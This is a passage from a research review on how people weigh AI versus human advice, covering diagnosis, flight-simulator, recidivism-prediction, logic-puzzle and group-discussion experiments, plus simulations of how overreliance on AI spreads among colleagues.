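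Neither error would change the decision in this example, since A remains the less likely illness in every row. Someone with these average weights would choose the more likely illness with any combination of up to three advisers. The weights affect only how confident that person is and what they choose when the evidence is evenly balanced. But participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 in the weight on their own evidence. Anyone whose weight on the symptom was above 2, and who was average otherwise, would have overruled two human clinicians who were more likely to be right.

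Other studies have found the same preference for one's own evidence. In an abstract version of the task, with coloured balls in place of symptoms, Schöbel and colleagues estimated weights of 1.22 for people's own evidence and 0.78 for other people's choices. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to the judgments of professional radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists. Access to its predictions still did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading.

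The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who give an AI too little weight still do better with it than without it, whereas people who ignore this overlap can do worse. The diagnosis experiment ruled out the overlap by making all the evidence independent, so it probably makes combining advice look easier than it is in a hospital.

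### When human and AI clinicians disagree

The clearest evidence of a preference for humans comes from pairs of scenarios in which human and AI clinicians swapped roles. In one scenario, for example, one human supported the illness that the symptom pointed to and two AIs disagreed, and in its counterpart one AI supported it and two humans disagreed. The table shows how often participants chose that illness.

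| Clinicians who agreed with the symptom | Clinicians of the other kind who disagreed | Correct probability | Humans agreed | AIs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 87% | 81% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 91% | 85% |
| 2 | 0 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The differences in the first and third rows were statistically significant. The last row showed no difference, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect, since more than half of the confidence ratings were already at 90% or above. But the last row is also the only one in which the human and AI clinicians did not contradict each other. People may have no general reluctance to accept an AI's diagnosis and still side with the human when the two disagree.

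### Advisers of unequal accuracy

Colleagues and programs are rarely equally accurate, so the second study varied the accuracy of the advisers from 56% to 99%. Fifty new participants worked through 72 scenarios, each with three advisers of one kind and one of the other. A bar chart in every scenario showed how accurate each source was, whereas the first study had stated the accuracy only once.

To handle this, the model only needs to weight each piece of evidence by the natural logarithm of accuracy / (1 − accuracy) instead of by 0.69. The weight is 0.20 for a source that is right 55% of the time and 0.62 for one that is right 65% of the time.

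The preference for humans disappeared. Human and AI advice each had a weight of 0.30, and participants' own evidence had a weight of 0.72. In one scenario, three AI clinicians, each 65% accurate, diagnosed diverticulitis, while a human clinician and the symptom, each 55% accurate, pointed to appendicitis. The correct probability of diverticulitis was 81%, but the estimated weights, again without the intercept, give only 59%.

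Participants considered how accurate the advisers were as well as how many agreed. They followed the majority 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone dissenter, and just under a third of the time when they were less accurate, whether the majority was human or AI. But they responded very little to the overall strength of the evidence, choosing the likelier illness 68% of the time both when its probability was 56% and when it was 99%.

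Zhong and colleagues suggest that keeping track of different accuracies was mentally demanding, so participants made less use of all the advice. They did not test this, and there are other possible explanations. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, switching from one to the other at an accuracy of about 64%. Their formula, on the same log-odds scale, is:

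perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

This implies a weight of 0.96 for evidence that is 66.7% accurate, close to what human advisers received in the first study. The implied weight falls to 0.73 at 90% accuracy and 0.61 at 99%. Some discounting was therefore to be expected once the second study introduced highly accurate advisers, but not a weight as low as 0.30. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react too little to the number of signals, which would have further reduced the influence of the three-person majorities.

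Careless answering could account for some of the rest. Someone who answers at random gives every source a weight of zero, so a few such people would lower every average weight. But carelessness alone would reduce all the weights by about the same proportion, and the weight on human advice fell by 70% while the weight on participants' own evidence fell by about half.

The model may also poorly describe how people use advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. A log-odds model gave weights of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for people's first judgments, but it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in their final answers. A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people ignore a recommendation that agrees with them and move about halfway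 to a probability of 50% when it disagrees. A low average weight can therefore occur even when people change their minds a lot in response to some advice and not at all in response to the rest.

These problems make it hard to say why the preference for human advisers disappeared. If the gap between human and AI advice shrank to about a third, as the overall weight on advice did, it would have been only about 0.04, which a study of 50 people could easily miss. The two studies also differed in their participants, scenarios and displays, so the varying accuracies may not have been the cause.

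### Whether the preference for humans is social

Zhong and colleagues define normative influence as extra weight given to one of two equally accurate sources, so they interpret the preference for humans in the first study as social. A social influence would be surprising, because participants sat alone at their computers and read about imaginary clinicians who could not approve or disapprove of what they did.

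Schöbel and colleagues point out that even without an audience, people can respond to the expectations of imagined others. In their medical experiment, participants gave a weight of 1.12 to a medical director's diagnosis and 0.85 to that of a colleague of equal rank, although the instructions described both as equally accurate. Schöbel and colleagues interpret this difference as deference to authority, a form of normative influence. But a participant might reasonably doubt the instructions, because a hospital would probably choose a director who was better at diagnosis than an assistant.

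The same doubt is a serious problem for the comparison of humans with AI. As the earlier table shows, a weight of 0.87 is correct for an adviser who is right 64.6% of the time. If participants believed that the AI clinicians were just two percentage points less accurate than the instructions stated, that belief would have produced the entire gap without any social motive.

Participants may also have doubted that the AI clinicians were independent. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that people might see several AIs as a single entity, and anyone who suspected that two AIs ran the same program would be right to give the second less weight. If this explanation is correct, people should prefer humans when two clinicians of the same kind agree, but not when one human faces one AI. The results fit this loosely, since the one-against-one comparison was the only one with conflicting advice that showed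 no significant difference. But the evidence is weak, because the gap there was six percentage points, as large as the significant gap in the row below it.

To rule out differences in informational influence, the researchers tested whether participants' confidence rose equally with the strength of the evidence for human and AI advisers. This test needs a limit below which a difference counts as negligible. They started with a standardised difference of 0.425, which is small to medium by psychology's conventions, and doubled it to 0.85 because detecting the smaller difference would have required a larger sample. On the scale of their model, the doubled limit was 0.204 in either direction, and the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.197 to 0.068. The result only just passed, and would have failed under the original limit. The second study's result passed by a similar margin. A small sample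 makes a finding less certain, but it is not a reason to treat a larger difference as negligible. The researchers acknowledge that the test excludes only large differences, and a two-point difference in perceived accuracy is not large.

The second study gives another reason to suspect that beliefs about accuracy explain the preference. Showing each source's accuracy in every scenario should remove a preference that comes from doubts about the AI, but it has no obvious bearing on a wish for human approval. Zhong and colleagues suggest instead that the displays drew attention away from who the advisers were, which would also fit the results.

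Reciprocity provides a better test for normative influence. In *Reciprocity of social influence*, Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018) asked participants to estimate where a dot had appeared on a screen. Participants saw a partner's estimate, then took turns with the partner at revising their answers. A program secretly controlled the partner's answers, moving them a long way towards the participant's estimate in one part of the experiment and hardly at all in another.

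Participants moved further towards their partner's estimates when it had been giving way to them, but only if they thought it was human. Participants rated the partner as equally accurate whether or not it gave way, so beliefs about accuracy do not explain the difference. Yet overall, participants moved 42% of the way to the partner's estimate when they thought it was a computer, compared with 34% when they thought it was human. A researcher who took greater weight on advice as a sign of normative influence would have concluded that computers exert more of it than people do.

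*Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022), the brain-imaging study mentioned earlier, repeated the comparison with 60 people who worked with both kinds of partner, and again found reciprocity only towards partners they believed were human. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* reports no reciprocity towards either a robot or a computer. People seem to feel a social obligation towards human advisers that they don't feel towards machines, as Zhong and colleagues suspected, but the weights in the diagnosis experiment cannot show that this obligation influenced participants.

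### Why algorithms outweigh crowds but not clinicians

The preference for human advisers seems to contradict the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, in which people estimating the size of crowds gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the average guess of 5,000 other people. One difference is that Bogert's participants had to guess how accurate each source was, and many probably expected a trained algorithm to count better than strangers. Zhong and colleagues stated the same accuracy for both sources, which removed much of the algorithm's advantage. The figure they chose, 66.7%, may even have counted against the AI, since it might seem respectable for a doctor with limited information but poor for a machine.

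The human advisers were also clinicians. Many people may think that doctors are better than an AI at diagnosis, and such beliefs predicted whose advice people used in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues. But in the experiments with physicians reported in *Do as AI say*, participants showed neither an aversion to AI advice nor a preference for it, and they often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice.

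The kind of AI may matter too. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system and 0.55 each to a personal AI and a human expert. These are weights on advice, so their size can't be compared with that of the log-odds weights. The 95% confidence interval for the human expert, 0.37 to 0.71, also includes the company system's 0.65.

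Seeing both sources at once is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Riva's participants also saw a human and an AI estimate side by side, and they moved closer to the AI's estimate when counting dots. But they could choose any number between the two estimates, while participants in the diagnosis experiment had to choose one illness and so reject one source's advice. No experiment described here varied only whether people could compromise.

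## Experiments on groups that share an algorithm

The participants in the diagnosis experiment read about fictional colleagues. In a real office, several people may see the same score and how the others interpreted it, so automation bias and social bias can both affect the same decision.

### How the two biases combine

Suppose the benefits office confirms a finding of fraud only if three reviewers approve it. The program has wrongly rated a claim as fraud, and each reviewer, working alone, would accept that rating with probability 0.3. If the three judge independently, the office confirms the false finding with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If the second and third reviewers copy the first, the probability is 0.3, about 11 times as high.

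Real reviewers probably copy some of the time. If *p* is the chance that a reviewer working alone would accept the wrong rating, and *c* is the chance that each later reviewer copies an approval without judging the claim, then:

chance that the mistake gets through = *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*)²

The table compares careful reviewers, who accept a wrong rating 10% of the time, with reviewers whose automation bias raises this to 30%.

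| Chance that each reviewer alone accepts the wrong rating | Nobody copies | Later reviewers copy half the time | Later reviewers always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.127 | 0.300 |

Automation bias makes each reviewer more likely to make a mistake, and copying removes the benefit of having several reviewers. Copying does more harm in this example, since three reviewers with automation bias who judge independently let through fewer mistakes than three careful reviewers who copy each other.

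As the mammography figures suggested, a shared algorithm can also lead people to make the same errors when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10% of honest claims as fraudulent. Each of three reviewers accepts 30% of those flags and wrongly finds fraud in 2% of the other honest claims, so each errs on 4.8% of honest claims overall. All three would err on the same claim about once in 370 honest claims, rather than the once in 9,000 expected if their errors were unrelated, because their mistakes cluster on the claims that the program got wrong.

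Even the figure of 0.027 assumes that all wrong ratings are equally hard to spot. If each reviewer accepts each wrong rating in one half with probability 0.1 and each in the other half with probability 0.5, the average probability is still 0.3, but the chance that all three accept a given wrong rating rises to 0.063 on average. Finding that colleagues share more mistakes than expected by chance therefore doesn't show that they copied one another.

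The protection also depends on the rule for combining judgments. If two approvals out of three were enough, independent reviewers would let the wrong rating through with probability 0.216, not much better than one reviewer alone. But requiring all three to approve means rejecting more correct ratings. If each reviewer accepts a correct rating 90% of the time, all three accept it only 73% of the time.

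### Two-person crews in the flight simulator

After the solo simulator experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person helps. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. All had an aid that failed 12 times, as it had in the earlier experiment. In each pair, the pilot flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

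The crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each, and having a second person did not significantly change either number. If a student alone misses 31% of the unannounced events, two equally attentive students checking independently would both miss only about 10% of them, which would reduce omission errors from 1.85 to about 0.6. By the same reasoning, commission errors would fall from 3.25 to about 1.8.

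One possible reason is that the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic. Another is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three, watching for brief flashes on a screen, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Some co-pilots may also have noticed a problem and kept quiet, or spoken up and then given way to the pilot. Only this last explanation involves conformity, and the error counts can't distinguish it from the others. A parallel NASA study found that crews of professional pilots made these errors too, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

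Skitka also varied the training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. This group made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. No form of training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen reduced neither kind of error. Training may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas an unannounced event gives no cue, so catching it takes constant attention.

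### Groups predicting whether defendants will reoffend

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, studied groups that discussed each case, whereas the crews had divided roles and little time to talk. The researchers recruited 326 crowd workers, who read profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The workers also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used for this purpose.

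After practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six more cases alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, which discussed the six cases in an anonymous chatroom and had to agree on each answer. The researchers had planned groups of three, but dropouts left 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Everyone saw the program's prediction before answering, and each correct answer earned a bonus of 40 cents.

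| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Disagreed when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Groups relied on the program more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. They followed 76% of its correct predictions and 68% of its wrong ones, a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for individuals.

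Whether the extra reliance is harmful depends on how often the program is right. Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, so they are more accurate overall if it is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases used here, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If people behaved the same way with a program that was right 80% of the time, groups would be correct in about 67% of cases and individuals in about 60%.

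The chat logs offer a possible explanation for the extra reliance. Many groups opened the discussion with the program's prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to settle disagreements, including one who wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Using the prediction this way reverses the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the algorithm.

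If groups used the program as a tiebreaker, that could explain most of the difference without any pressure to conform. Suppose each member leans towards the program's answer as often as the individuals did, 53% of the time when it is wrong and 63% when it is right. Suppose also that groups of three follow their majority, and pairs that disagree follow the program. With the actual mix of pairs and threes, the groups would then follow 65% of wrong predictions and 77% of correct ones. The observed figures were 68% and 76%.

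The match is close, but the calculation assumes that all cases are equally persuasive, and another of the study's findings doesn't fit it well. Groups whose members differed most in how they weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge should have needed a tiebreaker more often, yet they agreed with the program only 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this result because there were only 13 of these diverse groups.

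Chiang and colleagues suggest that social pressure also played a part. Members who kept reminding the group of the program's prediction may have seemed to be defending its authority, and others may have agreed with them to reach a consensus. In one group of three, a participant who had argued that the defendant would probably reoffend finally wrote, "I'll go with what you guys think." This looks like conformity, but the researchers did not record what people privately believed after the discussion, so it is unclear how common such cases were.

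When groups correctly rejected a wrong prediction, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues think groups reject a prediction when one member strongly disagrees with it and accept it when everyone is unsure. Groups were about equally accurate for Black and White defendants, while individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants. Other measures of fairness showed no significant difference.

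The groups showed little sign of following the program to avoid blame. Members gave it more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but not significantly more of the responsibility for wrong ones.

### Teams solving logic puzzles

A much smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles and advice from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had written its answers in advance, 13 of them correct and 6 wrong. They made the first nine correct to build trust.

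Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. The 22 students who worked alone then saw the advice and gave a final answer. The others worked in teams of four, using one of two procedures. Group-first teams discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave a team answer, then saw the advice and had another minute to reach a final answer. AI-first teams saw the advice before any discussion and then had two minutes to talk.

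| | Members' private answers combined | After discussion without AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-first teams | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |
| AI-first teams | 57.9% | not applicable | 78.9% |

Students who worked alone finished with 69.1% correct, almost the same as the AI's 68.4%. The teams did better than the AI, but not significantly.

Natali and colleagues measured automation bias as the pathology study did, by counting switches from right answers to wrong ones. They found less of it in teams than among students working alone, and less in group-first teams than in AI-first ones. But the group-first teams also kept wrong answers more often when the AI was right. These teams relied on the AI less overall, so their lower automation bias does not show that they were better at judging when to rely on it.

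These findings rest on very few teams. The paper reports six, but its statistical tests cover 57 answers from AI-first teams and 76 from group-first teams, which at 19 puzzles per team implies three AI-first teams and four group-first teams. Even seven teams would have seen only 42 wrong suggestions in total, and the measure excludes every puzzle that a team had wrong from the start. Teams might also switch less for a simpler reason. Several people often support a team's correct answer, so more people have to be persuaded to change it than when a student works alone.

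The comparison of the two procedures is also weak. AI-first teams finished 4 points ahead, but they had started 8 points ahead, so group-first teams improved more, even though they had half as much time to consider the advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that discussing a puzzle first made teams commit to an answer and give little weight to the AI's advice. That would fit Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people who had written down an answer were harder to sway, but the difference in time could explain it equally well.

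Natali and colleagues also conclude that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does, but the results from the group-first teams, the clearest test of this claim, don't support it. Discussion alone cut their errors from 38 to 32, and the step that added the AI cut them to 19. That step also included another minute of discussion, so the AI may not account for all of the second drop.

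### Second opinions

Group discussion mixes arguments, social pressure and the need to agree. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, removed most of these influences by showing people another person's answer without any conversation. In their first experiment, 428 crowd workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. All of them saw an AI's predictions, which were correct for 15 of the 20 reviews. Three quarters of the participants also saw a second opinion on every review.

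The second opinions came from real people who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's predictions. The researchers chose three groups of these people, who had agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% and 30% of the time. Participants who saw any of these opinions relied less on the AI than those who saw none. Their overreliance fell and their underreliance rose, and both changes were larger when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy did not change significantly.

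With the second opinions that agreed with the AI most, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so the rise in underreliance applied to three times as many decisions as the fall in overreliance. On these figures, second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. At 75%, they would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points, which is too small a loss for the experiment to detect reliably.

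Participants seem to have had little idea how accurate the second opinions were. Based on the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report, the second opinions that agreed with the AI least were right about only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than guessing. They still reduced reliance on the AI, and did so more than the most accurate set of opinions, which was right 72% of the time. Participants may have treated disagreement as a sign that the AI was unreliable without working out whether the AI or the second opinion was wrong.

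Participants were no more likely to follow the AI when a peer agreed with it, and when the peer agreed with an AI that was wrong, they followed it less often than those who saw no second opinion. If people took a colleague's agreement as a reason to stop checking, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps participants had already seen the AI and the peer disagree on other reviews and had become warier of both.

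In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another crowd worker and others that it came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to how much people relied on the main AI. If a wish to agree with other people had driven the effect, the human label should have strengthened it. But an anonymous crowd worker exerts far less social pressure than a colleague would, so we can infer little from this result about how people behave in offices.

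In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Among everyone who had this option, underreliance still rose, while the fall in overreliance was not significant. Only about a third of them used the option. From this third, Lu and colleagues took 31 people whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI and matched them with similar people who did not have the option. Overreliance was 47% in the first group and 61% in the second, and underreliance did not rise significantly.

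This is promising but weak evidence for second opinions on request. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and people who seek another view may differ from their matches in ways that a survey does not measure. Participants were also not very good at knowing when to ask. In the matched condition, those who used the option asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

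### An AI that argues against the group

In Asch's experiment, most subjects resisted the majority when a single other person dissented. People are often reluctant to dissent, so researchers have tried having a language model do it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, again studied predictions of reoffending. Each participant first made a private prediction and then saw the recommendation of a program called RiskComp. The group discussed the case, members could revise their predictions, and the group then decided by majority.

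Some groups had a devil's advocate, a chatbot that argued against either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's majority. In one version it only asked critical questions at the start, and in another it also replied to what people said. Groups with the interactive chatbot that challenged RiskComp used the program significantly better, more often following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Challenging the majority had no significant effect.

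The interactive challenger helped mostly with ordinary cases, rather than those where the groups most needed help. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out many Black defendants with few earlier crimes. Its predictions were correct for 66% of defendants overall but only 48% of those in that group. Participants who worked with the interactive challenger made the best decisions but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. An organisation that chose its tools by asking staff which they liked might therefore reject the interactive challenger.

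A majority is harder to challenge when it also has power. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a candidate for promotion in one task and a contractor in the other. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors could also decide whether the junior received a bonus.

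Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had a chatbot that posted counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

The chatbot's own counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction with the outcome by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. They did not change psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without suffering for it. The private channel lowered psychological safety by 1.4 points and left juniors feeling more excluded, because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior said of the chatbot, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Hiding the source protected the junior's identity but removed any influence the objection would have had coming from a human colleague.

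Across the study, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. That figure doesn't measure conformity, because three people will usually outvote one even if that person never gives way. The tasks also had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the chatbot improved decisions or whether agreeing with the seniors was a mistake.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same team, tested only the counterarguments, with 48 people in 12 groups. It found that juniors and seniors were both more satisfied when the chatbot took part. The later study probably includes the same participants, because the average and spread of the juniors' psychological safety with the chatbot are exactly the same in both reports. If so, the earlier report does not independently confirm the later study's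 result on satisfaction.

### Why the results differ

These experiments had conflicting results on whether other people make reliance on an algorithm better or worse, but they also differed in almost every feature that could affect those results.

| Experiment | People deciding | Private answer before the advice | Accuracy of the aid | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 1 or 2 | No | Described as high | The pilot |
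| Chiang and colleagues, 2023 | 1, 2 or 3 | No | 57% | Everyone had to agree |
| Natali and colleagues | 1 or 4 | Yes | 68% | The individual or team |
| Lu and colleagues | 1, with or without a second opinion | No | 75% | The individual |
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | A group | Yes | 66% | The majority |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | No | No correct answer | The group |

The size of the group affects both social pressure and how people settle disagreements. Asch's figures suggest that a co-pilot or one second opinion should create little pressure, while the three seniors should create a lot. Two people who disagree also have no majority, so if they must give one answer, they need another way to choose, and in the reoffending experiment the obvious way was to follow the program.

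The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the conflict between the reoffending and logic-puzzle experiments. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, so one person may be enough to stop the team from following bad advice. Nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Crowd workers who judged the same defendants without the program were right only 47.5% of the time and often disagreed with one another, so a group of them would have little basis for rejecting a prediction the program presents with confidence.

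It may also matter whether people form their own answers before they see the algorithm's. The logic teams had private answers to compare before they saw any output from the AI, whereas the groups predicting reoffending saw the program's prediction from the start. Among these studies, only Natali and colleagues varied the order within one experiment, but they had too few teams, and time limits that differed too much, to isolate its effect.

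The accuracy of the aid determines whether a change in reliance is good or bad. Discussion made people rely more on COMPAS, and on those figures this improves their decisions if the program is right more than 54% of the time. Second opinions made people rely less on the AI that judged film reviews, which improves their decisions if the AI is right less than 66% of the time. With a highly accurate aid, discussion like that in the COMPAS experiment would help even though it increased overreliance, and routine second opinions would hurt even though they reduced it. Each threshold comes from a single experiment, and people might behave differently with a better aid.

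None of this shows how often people in groups gave up a correct judgment to agree with others. To measure conformity directly, researchers need to know how a person's answer changes in response to other people's answers while the algorithm's advice stays the same. Lu and colleagues come closest, because they randomly assigned participants to see different second opinions alongside the same AI prediction. Their design measures movement towards another person's view, but it can't separate informational from normative influence, and participants never met the people whose opinions they read.

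The other designs measure conformity only indirectly or not at all. Skitka, and Chiang and colleagues in their 2023 experiment, compared the final decisions of groups and individuals, which could differ because of loafing, tiebreaking or persuasion. The 2024 experiment with the devil's advocate recorded private predictions at the start, but people then saw the program's recommendation and talked to the group before revising them, so either could have caused a change. The group-first logic teams separated discussion from AI advice, but each team gave a single answer, which may hide remaining disagreement. A stronger experiment would record each member's private answer before the advice, after it and after the discussion.

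## How colleagues affect each other's reliance on AI

Colleagues can influence how someone works as well as what answer they give. A new reviewer in the benefits office may notice that everyone else confirms high fraud scores within a minute, without opening the file. If the reviewer picks up this habit without hearing a colleague's opinion on any particular claim, the result is automation bias with a social cause. In the three-reviewer calculation, such a habit would raise each reviewer's own chance of accepting a wrong rating, even if nobody copied anyone's decision.

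A recent simulation shows how habits like this might spread through a workplace. Studies of people have tested only parts of this process, and some found social pressure in the opposite direction.

### Information cascades

People may take a colleague's habits as evidence and copy them, which can start an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt something, which here could be an AI tool. Each has some private evidence about it and can see what those before them chose, but not why.

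Ann goes first and follows her own evidence. If she adopts the tool, Bob can infer that her evidence was favourable. He adopts it too if his own evidence is favourable, and tosses a coin if it is unfavourable, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If Bob adopts the tool, Carol knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh her own evidence even if it is unfavourable, so she adopts the tool either way. The next person therefore learns nothing new from her choice and is in the same position she was, so everyone after her adopts the tool too.

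Suppose each person's evidence is right two-thirds of the time, as in the diagnosis experiment. If the first two people adopt the tool, the odds that it is worth having are 2.5 to 1. The odds are still 2.5 to 1 when the hundredth person sees 99 adoptions. Across all possible sequences, about 29% of groups cascade to the wrong choice, which is hardly better than the 33% error rate of one person judging alone.

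If people could see each other's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right choice. Cascades are also fragile because someone in Carol's position is only slightly in favour, so a little new information can change the outcome.

### Biswas's population model

The difference between seeing colleagues' evidence and seeing only their behaviour is also central to *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), a simulation in which simple programs, called agents, stand for workers. Biswas did not fit the agents' behaviour to data from real users, so the results show what would follow from certain assumptions, and the exact figures are not forecasts.

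In each of 100 rounds, 400 agents go through the same steps:

1. Each agent gets a task, which it can solve alone, hand to the AI and accept the answer unchecked, or hand to the AI and verify the answer.
2. It estimates the value of each option from its own ability, the effort involved and its current belief about the AI.
3. It chooses an option, favouring the ones with higher values.
4. It observes a result and updates its belief about the AI.

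An AI answer scores 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. An agent's trust is the score it expects. The value of accepting an answer unchecked is this trust minus the small cost of using the AI. Verifying adds the benefit of correcting errors but also the cost of checking. It is the better of the two when:

½ × *m* × P(partly correct) + *e* × *p* × P(wrong) > cost of checking

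Here *m* is the chance of repairing a partly correct answer, *e* the chance of noticing a wrong one, and *p* the chance of then solving the task without help. Suppose an agent thinks that 20% of the AI's answers are partly correct and 30% are wrong, and that *m* is 0.5, *e* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.5. The benefit of checking is then 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. On a fairly hard task, the burden of checking is about 0.15, so the agent slightly prefers not to check. With Biswas's usual settings, it would accept answers unchecked about 1.1 times as often as it checked them.

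Agents that verify an answer learn how good it was, while those that accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism, as if some errors went unnoticed. An agent that stops checking therefore loses its best source of information about whether to start again.

### Learning from colleagues and copying them

Biswas then connected the agents in networks and compared two kinds of social influence, using a poor AI and hard tasks. Overreliance was measured as an average score over all tasks, with 1 point for each wrong answer an agent accepted unchecked, half a point for each partly correct one, and 0 otherwise. This score counts some bad luck as overreliance, since accepting an answer can be the best choice and still turn out badly.

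When agents learned from their contacts' results with the AI, average overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 whatever the shape of the network, even when a few agents had far more connections than the rest. The agents came to agree about how good the AI was, but their average opinion did not change. For example, if two agents have trust levels of 0.8 and 0.4 and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they end at 0.7 and 0.5, and the average is still 0.6.

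This result depends on influence being unrelated to opinion. In another version, agents shared their beliefs about the AI instead of their results. When Biswas made the best-connected agents unusually sceptical, overreliance fell from 0.30 to 0.27. Making those agents unusually trusting raised the others' trust but hardly changed their behaviour.

The second kind of influence had a much larger effect. Agents could now see how many of their contacts had accepted AI answers unchecked in the previous round, and this made doing the same more attractive:

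value of accepting unchecked = trust − cost of using the AI + *s* × share of contacts who did so

If the strength of the influence, *s*, is 0.3 and 80% of an agent's contacts accept answers unchecked, the value of doing the same rises by 0.24. The agent in the earlier example would now accept answers unchecked about 12 times as often as it verified them. Across the population, overreliance rose to about 0.51, and agents chose to verify less than 1% of the time, down from 29%.

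Biswas calls this a cascade, but it differs from Carol's. Carol copies others because their choices change what she believes about the tool. Biswas's agents simply gain something by doing what their contacts do, without inferring anything about the AI from it. Biswas interprets this gain as unchecked use coming to feel normal. The direction of the effect therefore follows from the assumption. The simulation also shows that a moderate gain from matching others can almost eliminate checking, because many agents were already close to indifferent about it.

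### The tipping condition

Biswas also asked whether a population could tip suddenly from careful to careless. To answer this mathematically, Biswas reduced the choice to two options, accepting answers unchecked and being careful. Let *u* be the share of agents that accept answers unchecked, *c* the advantage of being careful before any social influence, and θ how strongly agents favour the better option. The population can settle only where:

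*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*))

The function σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The equation holds when the share of careless agents creates just enough social pull to keep that share constant.

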